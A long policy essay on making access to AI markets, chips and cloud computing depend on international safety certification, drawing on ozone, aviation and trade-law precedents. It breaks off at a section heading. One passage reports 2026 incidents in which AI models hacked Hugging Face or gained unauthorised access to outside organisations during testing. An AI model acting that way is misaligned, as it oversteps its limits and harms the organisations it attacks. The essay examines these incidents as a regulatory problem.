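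Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty at first, but by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade ban was essential to widening participation. Each country that joined left the outsiders with fewer trading partners, which increased the pressure on them to join. South Korea, the usual example, had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992 when it faced exclusion from the markets where it sold refrigerators and air conditioners.

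The trade ban was in the ozone treaty from the beginning, but China and India still stayed out. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market. Because all this happened within a few years, nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the ban from that of the money. The ban probably worked best on exporters like South Korea, and countries with large home markets probably also needed to be paid.

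The treaty also had the advantage that anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A year later, researchers traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

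### What carries over to AI

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that agreements with a trade component are more likely to work. The review is weaker evidence than it seems, because its clear successes were treaties about trade and finance, not safety agreements with trade penalties attached. But it also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice likely to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

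Whether such a mechanism would work for AI depends on how closely AI resembles the areas where it has worked.

| | Aviation | Finance | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Detailed, built up since 1944 | 40 recommendations, 11 outcomes | Named chemicals and quantities | Few, and mostly about process |
| Visible violations | Crashes are public; weak oversight is not | Mostly hidden | Measurable in the air | Mostly hidden |
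| Indispensable markets | United States and EU | Major banking centres | Western buyers of appliances | United States, China and EU; suppliers of chips |
| Moving the product across borders | Planes must land at an airport | Payments pass through banks that keep records | Goods pass through customs | Weights can be copied online; chips are physical |
| Military value | High, but the system covers only civil aircraft | Low | Low | High, and civilian models have military uses |

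The lack of agreed AI safety standards is the most immediate obstacle. The FAA could downgrade Mexico's safety rating without a dispute over what counts as good oversight, because the United States and Mexico had long accepted ICAO's rules. China accepts them too. It recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards, and the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists China in Category 1. Rival countries can evidently tolerate each other's assessments when these rest on a long-established technical standard that both accept.

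AI standards would also have to change much faster. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, doubt that an international body could keep its standards up to date with the technology. Even in aviation, a third of ICAO's members lack adequate procedures for updating their laws and regulations on time. A standard can also cause unintended harm. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, whose greenhouse effect turned out to be a serious problem, and that members took decades to correct this.

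Of the three cases, finance is the most like AI in how hard violations are to see. An undeclared training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and a regulator that ignores the notices it receives may look diligent from abroad until something goes wrong. Inspectors would have to rely on files and interviews. Reliance on that kind of evidence let many countries adopt FATF's rules without enforcing them. Test purchases like those in *Global Shell Games* may be worth copying. An inspector could pose as a customer of a cloud provider and see whether anybody asks what a very large order of chips is for.

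In AI, as in aviation and finance, most countries depend on a few large markets. A developer in a small country needs foreign customers and chips as badly as Volaris needs American airports. This dependence is weaker for the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because they have the leading developers and are also among the largest markets. In aviation and finance, countries with large markets mainly put pressure on those with smaller ones.

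Software moves more easily than anything these systems control. Officials can refuse a landing slot or stop a shipment of refrigerators, but they can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to change to deal with this. Chips and paid online services are more promising targets for control, since a chip has to physically cross a border and a foreign company that sells subscriptions needs a way to collect payment.

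The largest difference between AI and these precedents is its military value. The treaty that created ICAO applies only to civil aircraft, so a country can open its aviation authority to inspectors without showing them its air force. Trager and colleagues propose the same civil-military division for AI. But a company's general-purpose model can serve both a bank and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who examines it for one use also learns about the other.

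States have been willing to cheat on agreements or walk away from them when a technology had great military value. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reviews several such cases. The Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme despite having joined the treaty banning such weapons, and defectors exposed the programme. An Iranian opposition group, rather than international inspectors, revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Russia stopped inspections under its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States and suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Losing a few airline routes would not have changed any of these governments' decisions, and a government that sees advanced AI as decisive for its security may well make the same calculation.

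## How access to markets would be granted or refused

The most developed design for conditional market access in AI is Trager and colleagues' proposal of August 2023. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify the countries that met them. Member states, rather than the IAIO, would have the power to punish countries that failed. They would use their own laws to bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold specialised chips and other inputs from those countries.

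To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a standard that would require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They give 10^24 FLOP as an example of a threshold for models. Before creating such a model, a developer would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to its national regulator, so the IAIO's checks would cover notification.

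States would enforce the IAIO's certificates through their own trade laws, so it would not need a treaty. They could set it up as an independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership, and a small group of states could start without the others. Ho and colleagues warn that such groups make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

### Why the design certifies states and not companies

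Under the IAIO design, the national regulator deals with the company and the international body examines the regulator. The main reason for this arrangement is secrecy. An international team that inspected a frontier developer closely would probably learn how it trains its models, and some of the inspectors would come from rival countries. National regulators can also act quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, refers violations to the United Nations Security Council, a process that Trager and colleagues consider too slow and too political for AI.

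The drawback of certifying whole countries is that a company would keep or lose its export markets depending on whether its country passed, however careful the company itself was. Careful companies in a country that failed would have a reason to press their government for better rules, but they might wait years for a result. Importing countries could instead admit companies that accepted direct inspection. Trager and colleagues mention this option but expect it to be controversial, and they point out that it could make a country's certificate less valuable.

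States with leading developers would keep control of inspections at home, and their companies would face consistent rules abroad. Foreign competitors could not undercut them by skipping safety work. These states might also get more say in running the IAIO, as the most advanced nuclear states do on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A developing country might not be able to monitor its AI companies alone, so the IAIO would do this at its request, and the country would only have to supply the legal penalties. The IAIO or another body would also help spread safe AI technology. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to advanced models as a reward for joining, though they acknowledge that the most useful models may also be the most dangerous to share. For a country with no frontier developers, complying would take little effort, so even a modest reward might be enough to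 persuade it to join.

Members would still be tempted to leave enforcement to one another, since each loses something when it stops buying from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues propose that, after some lead time, countries should have to impose the trade restrictions in order to be certified. A member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. This version would be harder to launch, and they warn that if one key market left, others could follow one after another.

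### Bans on model services

Many companies sell access to their models over the internet, so nothing passes through customs. A market authority, such as a national AI regulator, would have to order the developer to stop selling and, if the developer refused, order app stores, payment companies and cloud hosts to stop serving it.

The authority would need evidence of where the model originated. In the IAIO design, this means the country where it was trained, which may not be where the company has its headquarters or servers. Officials cannot reliably determine this from a model's answers, so the seller should have to prove it with data-centre records that the regulator in the training country confirms.

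A ban can work quickly against a well-known closed service, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models did in June 2026, but there the government was acting against a company in its own territory. A foreign service is harder to shut out completely, because users can disguise their location and a local firm can buy access in bulk and resell it under its own name. A developer could also pretrain a model in an uncertified country and finish post-training in a certified one, so the rule would have to cover every stage. Some individuals would always get around a ban, but large business customers have more to lose, and they probably bring in much of the revenue.

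### Bans on products that contain AI

Customs officers and product safety authorities would enforce a ban on physical goods. If a car contains a model, the importer could declare which one, and an inspector could compare the file with a register of models from certified countries. This check is practical for unmodified copies, but changing even a few parameters produces a file that would not match the register. If the car calls a model on a remote server instead, the inspector has no file to compare, and the manufacturer can switch models after the car has crossed the border.

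Trager and colleagues would also cover AI used to develop a product. They cite chain-of-custody certification in forestry as a precedent. Nobody can tell by looking at a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles the wood. An AI version would require every supplier to record which models it used and pass the record on. Existing methods can mark digital files and show whether anyone has altered them, but they cannot reveal a model that an engineer consulted and left out of the record.

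A ban on all products made with the help of an uncertified model would create a great deal of paperwork and catch mainly honest firms. A washing machine manufacturer in a certified country might buy its motors from a supplier whose design software sends some calculations to an uncertified model. The manufacturer might not know this, and neither might the supplier if the software company had recently changed models. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar rule for goods made with CFCs. A ban limited to products that contain or call a frontier model would be much easier to enforce, but companies could still use uncertified models in their design offices.

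### Public purchasing rules

A government can refuse to buy products that depend on uncertified AI. Its purchasing agencies would enforce the rule through contracts that require bidders to name the models they use, obtain the same information from their subcontractors and open their records to inspection. A bidder that lied could lose the contract and owe damages. Because bidders would have to supply the evidence, the agency would not need to detect uncertified AI at the border.

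A procurement rule would cover only sales to the public sector, so a supplier could sell a certified version to the government and an uncertified one to everyone else. Agencies may also ask for exemptions when the best or cheapest product fails the test, and a rule with many exemptions would put little pressure on suppliers. But a government could apply the rule to its own purchases immediately. Before extending it to private trade, the government could learn from those contracts whether suppliers can trace the models they use.

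### Cloud access

A company that cannot buy enough chips can rent them abroad. Under the licensing standard that Trager and colleagues sketch, large data centres could not supply computing power to unlicensed AI companies or projects. The data centres would have to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes, and could lose their licence for breaking the rules. If certified countries also told their cloud providers to refuse large jobs from uncertified countries, the licensing rule would become a trade measure.

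Cloud providers would do most of the enforcement, supervised by national regulators. They would rely on the same customer checks that can reveal undeclared training runs, and these can miss developers that own their chips or use several providers. A developer in an uncertified country could also use a company registered in a certified country to hide its identity, or rent from a cloud provider in another uncertified country.

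One advantage of cloud access over chip sales is that the provider keeps control of the hardware. If a country lost its certificate, providers could stop serving its developers within hours, while chips already sold there would keep working.

### Chip exports

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar design centred on chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment in the same way.

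Export licensing offices and customs services in the producing countries would enforce the agreement. The AI chip supply chain suits this task because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control its most important steps. Many of the steps depend on a single company, whereas each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By Belfield's figures, only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip, so officials could avoid restricting ordinary electronics.

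Officials would need to know the final buyer before approving a shipment, and to confirm afterwards that the chips had stayed with that buyer. Belfield thinks a useful register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give each company in the chain a reason to check its customers. Members could also sell uncertified countries chips that have limited connections to other chips and so are hard to combine into a large cluster. A more drastic option is a chip that slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed approval.

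Withholding chips puts lasting pressure on a country because chips lose their value quickly. A developer that stockpiled them would fall behind competitors that could buy each new generation. But a refusal gives the country reason to smuggle chips, build its own chip industry or find ways to train with less compute. In 2024, Belfield considered smuggling small and self-sufficiency years away, and said the proposal would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. That has happened to some extent, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. But developers still need chips to serve millions of customers, so an export ban would limit how widely a country could use its models even if the ban could no longer prevent their training.

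Exporting countries must also avoid undercutting one another. Trager and colleagues note that existing export control groups have "no undercut" policies, which stop a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. Under their proposal, certification would be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, so a certified country could still be refused them for other reasons. A government that expects to be refused chips anyway therefore has less reason to comply.

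### When compliance pays

If a government thinks only about money, it complies when

C < p × V,

where C is the yearly cost of compliance, V is the yearly value of the trade at risk and p is how much non-compliance raises the chance of exclusion. V should be what the country would actually lose, after its exporters had found whatever other buyers they could.

These figures are invented. Country A gains $10 billion a year from AI exports, of which $6 billion comes from one large market. Compliance would cost it $2 billion a year for regulators, audits and slower product releases. If it does not comply, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting this, and there is a 50% chance that other countries then act together to exclude it. The chance of exclusion is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so the expected loss is 40% of $10 billion, or $4 billion. Country D has the same exports but a much larger home market and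 many more developers to regulate, so compliance would cost it $8 billion.

| Situation | Cost of compliance | Trade at risk | Expected loss at 40% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all markets take part | $2 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | Comply |
| A, its largest market stays open | $2 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | Refuse |
| A, largest market stays open and takes half the lost sales | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | Refuse |
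| D, sells mostly at home | $8 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | Refuse |
| D, also loses chip imports worth $15 billion a year to its economy | $8 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | Comply |
| D, makes most of its own chips and would lose only $3 billion from a chip ban | $8 billion | $13 billion | $5.2 billion | Refuse |

One large market that stays open is enough to reverse A's decision. For D, export bans on chips matter more than import bans on AI products, but only while D depends on foreign chips.

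Making enforcement a condition of certification would raise the chance that markets act. If that chance rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of exclusion would be 72%. A's expected loss would then be $2.9 billion, and it would comply even if its largest market stayed open, unless half the lost sales moved to that market. D would still refuse, even with an expected loss of $7.2 billion from import bans alone.

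A government could also pass the required laws but barely enforce them, as many countries did with the rules against money laundering. Suppose this costs country A $0.5 billion a year. If the audit has an 80% chance of detecting the pretense, A's total expected cost is $4.5 billion, more than the $2 billion cost of honest compliance. If the chance of detection falls below 30%, pretending becomes cheaper. A weak audit would therefore undermine the system even if every market enforced its findings.

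Real governments care about more than trade. If A's leaders valued unrestricted AI development at an extra $3 billion a year for security or prestige, the effective cost of compliance would be $5 billion, and they would refuse even if every market took part. An importing country that depends heavily on A's AI services would hurt its own businesses by excluding them, so A's government would expect it to hesitate.

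### Open-weight models, internal use and state projects

A market authority cannot recall an open-weight model, but it can forbid companies in its territory to sell services based on the model and forbid hosting sites to distribute it. Most of the losses would fall on local firms that had built products with the model, while the foreign developer might lose little because it gave the model away. Further training makes enforcement harder. If a firm in a certified country fine-tunes an uncertified model and sells the result, officials have to decide where the new model comes from. The sensible rule is to assign it the same origin as the model it was built on, but officials could struggle to prove that origin if the firm lied.

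For open-weight models, the threat of exclusion has to influence developers before they publish the weights. Many of these developers also sell hosted services and need new chips, so exclusion would hurt them. A certification standard could require national regulators to review the most capable models before their weights are published. Regulators could do this only if they had received notice of the training run.

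A company that uses a model only internally has no AI product to ban. An investment firm could use a model to make trades, or a drug company could use one to choose molecules and export only the pills. In principle the broad import rule covers the pills, but they carry no trace of the model. Limits on chips and cloud computing are more effective in these cases because they restrict what the company can train and run, whatever it sells. They would also affect a company developing a dangerous model for later release.

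Trager and colleagues limit the design to civilian AI, which they define as everything except AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that private companies do most of the advanced research, that arms control is slow and often fails, and that civilian rules could later influence military practice. These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but a government that disliked an audit could place a company's most advanced project under military authority, and the country could keep its certificate while the project continued. Export controls on chips might slow such a project even if it had no foreign customers to lose, unless the government gave it first claim on the chips already in the country.

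### The European Union's powers over its own market

The European Union can already restrict access to a large market on safety grounds, though it judges companies rather than countries. According to the European Commission, the EU's rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

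Under the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. If the company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. A company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

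*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a faster procedure for urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage. In such cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight points to a violation (a prima facie finding). In a normal case, the company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

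The same regulation gives inspectors the kind of access that an international audit would need. They can ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to stop logging their tests, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for their questions. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

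Publishing a model's weights for free does not by itself exempt a company from the Act. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of making a model available, which includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. It is harder to determine whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company, and two incidents from the summer of 2026 may test this.

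OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and in a separate incident an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

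On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the law.

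Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during testing, before release. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU could keep a finished model off its market but do little about a dangerous one that its developer was still testing, even if that model attacked organisations in Europe.

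These investigations differ from the audit that the Beijing signatories proposed. The Commission would examine two American companies under European law, using its own officials and experts. It would not assess whether the United States regulates AI adequately, and no other country would have to act on its findings. A company from a country with no AI safety rules can sell in Europe if it meets the EU's requirements. To adopt the IAIO design, the EU would have to accept the findings of an organisation it did not control and apply them to every company in a failing country, even those that had followed European rules.

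## Whether trade law permits such restrictions

If a government shut out AI products from countries that had failed an international audit, it would very probably break a basic rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include the United States, China and the European Union. It could still win a dispute over the restrictions, because WTO agreements contain exceptions. Whether an exception applied would depend largely on how the government designed and ran its scheme.

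### The rules on goods and services

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main agreement on trade in goods, requires each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to treat every other member's products as well as it treats any country's, and to treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. It also prohibits most import and export bans. If country B admits a car containing an AI model from country A but refuses an identical car from country C because C failed its audit, B discriminates by origin. Refusing to sell chips to C raises the same problem. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022.

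A second agreement, on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), covers compulsory rules about a product's characteristics or how its maker produces it. Most discussion of AI at the WTO has concerned electronic commerce, but da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, examines what the TBT Agreement means for AI regulation. Three of its duties matter most here:

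- Necessity: a rule must not restrict trade more than its purpose requires. National security and human safety are both accepted purposes.
- International standards: a government must base its rule on the relevant international standard if one exists and would work. WTO judges then presume that the rule is necessary.
- Recognition: a government must consider accepting foreign rules that achieve the same purpose, and must accept foreign test results where possible if they are reliable.

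Few AI standards exist yet, so the presumption offers little protection. A standard agreed by a closed group of countries would not qualify for it. In 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat one body's standard as international because countries could join the body only by invitation. It is also unclear whether the TBT Agreement would cover a certificate that describes a country's regulator rather than the product.

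The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser. A member must still treat all foreign countries alike, but it promises access and equal treatment with domestic firms only in the sectors it has listed. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, only about 30% of members' market access commitments on services supplied across borders are free of limitations. But a commitment can be strict. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges treated a United States ban on foreign gambling websites as a quota of zero on a service the country had agreed to admit.

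Governments have not settled which set of rules applies to generative AI. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, describes the choice as strategic.

| What crosses the border | Likely category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Good | GATT limits both import and export bans |
| A car with a model inside | Good | GATT applies, and the TBT Agreement may |
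| A subscription to a model on a foreign server | Service | Access depends on the importer's commitments |
| Downloaded model weights | Disputed | Each side will argue for the category that suits it |

A government that had made no commitments in the relevant service sector could close its market to all foreign chatbots. Admitting only those from certified countries would be harder, because governments must treat foreign countries alike in services as well as goods. Classifying AI as a service would therefore remove some legal obstacles to certification but not the main one.

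The earlier certification systems mostly avoided this problem. No country challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade ban in a WTO dispute. GATS excludes air traffic rights, so the FAA can restrict Mexican airlines without needing an exception, but AI has no comparable exemption.

### Shrimp and turtles

The closest precedent is a dispute over United States restrictions on shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles unless their nets have a turtle excluder device, a grid that lets the turtles escape. The United States required these devices on its own boats and, under a 1989 law, admitted trawled shrimp only from countries it had certified as protecting turtles, with some exemptions for fishing that did not harm turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

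In October 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, the organisation's highest court, accepted that the law served a legitimate purpose and treated American and foreign boats even-handedly. The ban fell within GATT's exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. But the opening clause to GATT's exceptions forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. The United States argued that its conservation goal could justify the discrimination. The judges rejected this because a good purpose would then excuse any way of pursuing it.

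The scheme failed because of how American officials applied it. They required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever their local conditions. They also refused shrimp caught with the approved devices if it came from an uncertified country. Applicants had no formal hearing, received no written reasons and could not appeal. *Understanding the WTO* adds that the United States gave countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, technical help, money and longer transition periods that it did not offer the four Asian countries. The United States had also negotiated seriously on a turtle treaty with the western hemisphere countries but not with the Asian ones.

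The United States kept the law but rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a programme different from the American one if it was "comparable in effectiveness". If a country seemed likely to fail, American officials would give it their reasons, suggest improvements and let it respond. They also began serious talks on an agreement to protect turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

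Malaysia challenged the new version, arguing that the United States had no right to make access depend on standards it had set alone. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in 2001, holding that such conditions may be a common feature of measures covered by the exceptions. The United States did not need to conclude a treaty, but it had to keep negotiating in good faith. Malaysia had never applied for certification, so the judges would not speculate about whether it would have passed.

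The 2001 ruling helps the Beijing proposal because it allows a country to make market access depend on how another country regulates. It also requires flexibility, which will be harder to provide for AI. Officials can compare how many turtles two fleets catch, but auditors have no such measure for AI regulators. They will tend to compare laws and procedures instead, and may end up requiring essentially the same programme everywhere, which the judges rejected in 1998.

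Excluding careful AI companies because their country fails to meet the safety standards would also be a considerable legal risk. Under the revised guidelines, shrimp caught with the approved devices could be imported even from uncertified countries. An American court held that this violated the 1989 law, but its decision had not changed the guidelines by the time the Appellate Body ruled. The Appellate Body therefore did not have to decide whether a strict country-by-country ban would comply with trade law.

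### The defence of life and health

A government restricting AI models would probably rely on GATT's exception for measures "necessary" to protect human life or health, because the exception used in the shrimp case covers only natural resources. GATS has a matching exception. "Necessary" is a stricter test than that case's, under which the ban only had to relate to conservation. Judges consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work as well.

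Scientific uncertainty would not by itself defeat this defence. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the appeal judges held in 2001 that a government may choose its own level of protection and rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The defence is more likely to fail because a milder measure is available. A complainant would argue that the importing government could test each model, as the EU's rules already allow, without judging the exporting country. The best reply is that a dangerous model can behave well in tests, or cause harm before anyone sells it, and only the country where a company trains the model can supervise it before sale.

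The importing government would also need to connect the ban to harm at home. In the shrimp case, it helped that the turtles migrated through American waters. Cyberattacks cross borders even more easily, and evidence of a local victim would strengthen the government's argument. According to people cited by Stanciuc, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' attacks in the summer of 2026 had hit any organisations based in the EU.

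Panel rulings against the EU, won by Malaysia in 2024 and Indonesia in 2025, suggest how such a case might end. Both concerned EU limits on biofuel made from palm oil. The panels accepted the climate and environmental aims of the limits but found unjustifiable discrimination in how the EU administered them, partly because it had not reviewed its data on time. An AI scheme would be especially vulnerable to a complaint about late reviews. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a compute threshold that officials left unchanged for two years would be hard to defend as a measure of danger.

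### The security exception

GATT also lets a member take action it considers necessary for its "essential security interests", but only if the action concerns nuclear materials or arms and other supplies for the military, or is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". A further clause covers duties under the United Nations Charter, so a Security Council resolution would provide a strong defence. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* calls the security exception "extremely limited" and criticises an electronic commerce agreement for copying it.

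The United States has long maintained that each country judges its own security interests, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could examine whether an emergency existed. It then accepted Russia's defence for blocking Ukrainian goods in transit, because relations between the two countries had broken down after 2014. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because tensions over global overproduction did not amount to an emergency.

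On this reading, the exception fits export controls on chips better than certification, because chips can supply a foreign military. A permanent rule that applied to friends and rivals alike would look more like the steel tariffs. A government could call the rapid approach of dangerous AI an emergency, but a panel would probably want evidence of a serious breakdown in relations between particular states.

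Losing a WTO case may not matter much to a government determined to keep its measure. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing country can still appeal, which prevents the panel's ruling from taking effect, as the United States did after the steel rulings. The EU, China and many other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling against an EU measure on AI, but neither China nor the EU could count on getting one against an American measure.

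### What an auditor may ask to see

Some regional trade agreements also limit what a government can demand from a foreign software company. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids governments from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP) has a narrower clause that covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, Meltzer (2023) counts such clauses among the commitments that increase access to AI, and notes that they have exceptions for legitimate aims such as privacy and consumer protection. The CCIA, a technology industry association, asks governments to apply such clauses to AI in *Rules of the Road* (2023).

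The North American clause lets a regulator or court require source code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, provided the code is protected from disclosure. A government could probably demand code from a developer it suspected of hiding a training run, but a rule that every foreign developer must submit its code before selling anything would be much harder to defend. A private auditor or an international inspector might not qualify for the exception, because the exception refers to a regulatory body of a member country.

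Without source code, auditors can still test the model, read safety reports, check compute records and interview staff. It is less clear whether the clauses cover model weights, since no programmer wrote them. Certifying countries avoids most of the difficulty, because the clauses restrict what a government may demand from another country's companies. A developer's own regulator can inspect the code, so the importing government doesn't have to ask for it.

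Meltzer proposes further commitments that would help certification. For example, countries would agree to recognise one another's AI audits and would have a duty, modelled on the TBT Agreement, to base domestic AI rules on international standards.

### Retaliation over digital rules

At present, a government that restricts American AI companies has more to fear from American tariffs than from a WTO panel. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in a dispute over EU digital rules and taxes. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP, DHL and the French developer Mistral AI among the companies named.

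The dispute grew in 2026. In June the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued for a trade investigation of the Digital Markets Act if talks failed (*The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). The Act is the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. On 21 July, 25 members of Congress urged President Trump to act, according to Foo's *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (2026). Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million under the Act.

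Trump announced an investigation the next day and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The legal basis is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president punish foreign practices that the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The administration does not appear to have published findings against the EU's digital rules since then, but on 25 November the Trade Representative's office used the law to issue findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

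None of these threats was about the AI Act, but fines on OpenAI or Anthropic would be an obvious next target. The EU exported goods worth roughly €530 billion to the United States in 2024. At that level of trade, each extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5 billion a year in duties, more than four times the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. Most of those duties would fall on cars, medicines and other goods unrelated to AI, and their makers would press the EU to give way.

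In June 2026, after the American order cut off Europeans' access to Anthropic's top models, the European Commission also objected that export controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)).

### Disguised protectionism

Critics suspect that governments without leading AI companies regulate partly to hold back foreign ones. CCIA, which represents companies that the rules would restrict, wrote in 2023 that European rules appeared to be aimed at "blunting competitive challenges" as well as at social risks, and linked this to Europe's lack of large technology companies. A compute threshold mainly affects American and Chinese developers because they train most of the largest models. Still, a rule can be discriminatory even if it never mentions a country. The United States banned clove cigarettes, which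 came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, which were mostly American, and lost the resulting dispute in 2012. An AI scheme that exempted the kind of model local companies happened to make would risk losing a similar dispute.

The best protection is for importing countries to submit their own regulators to the same audit. Several other choices would also help, and the shrimp and tuna disputes supply a reason for most of them:

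- Open membership: any country that meets the standard can join and help to revise it. This answers the objection in the tuna case, though it also gives rivals a say in the rules.
- Published criteria: a government can see beforehand what it must do to pass. A secret framework like the one the White House uses to review new models would fail this test.
- Equivalence: a country can pass with different laws if they protect people equally well. Auditors would have to explain how they made the comparison.
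- Appeal: a country that fails receives written reasons and can contest them.
- Help with compliance: every country that needs money, training or extra time can get it on the same terms. American officials lost in 1998 partly because they had favoured their neighbours.

These choices would make a scheme slower and more expensive. Some would also weaken it, since an appeal could keep a dangerous model on sale for months. An emergency power to suspend a particular model, with a quick review afterwards, would address this better than a faster decision on a whole country's market access.

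WTO members could remove most of the legal doubt by granting a waiver. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies off the market. Its members trade rough diamonds only with one another. An AI waiver would fit the IAIO design well, but the WTO normally decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block it.

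## Whether the United States, China and other states would take part

As of December 2026, the United States rejects international control of AI, while China supports common rules but objects to trade restrictions on its technology. Neither joined the 21 countries that asked the United Nations in September to consider a body that could verify compliance. Both positions concern international regulation in general, so each government's view of training-run notices or audits has to be inferred.

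### What the United States has said

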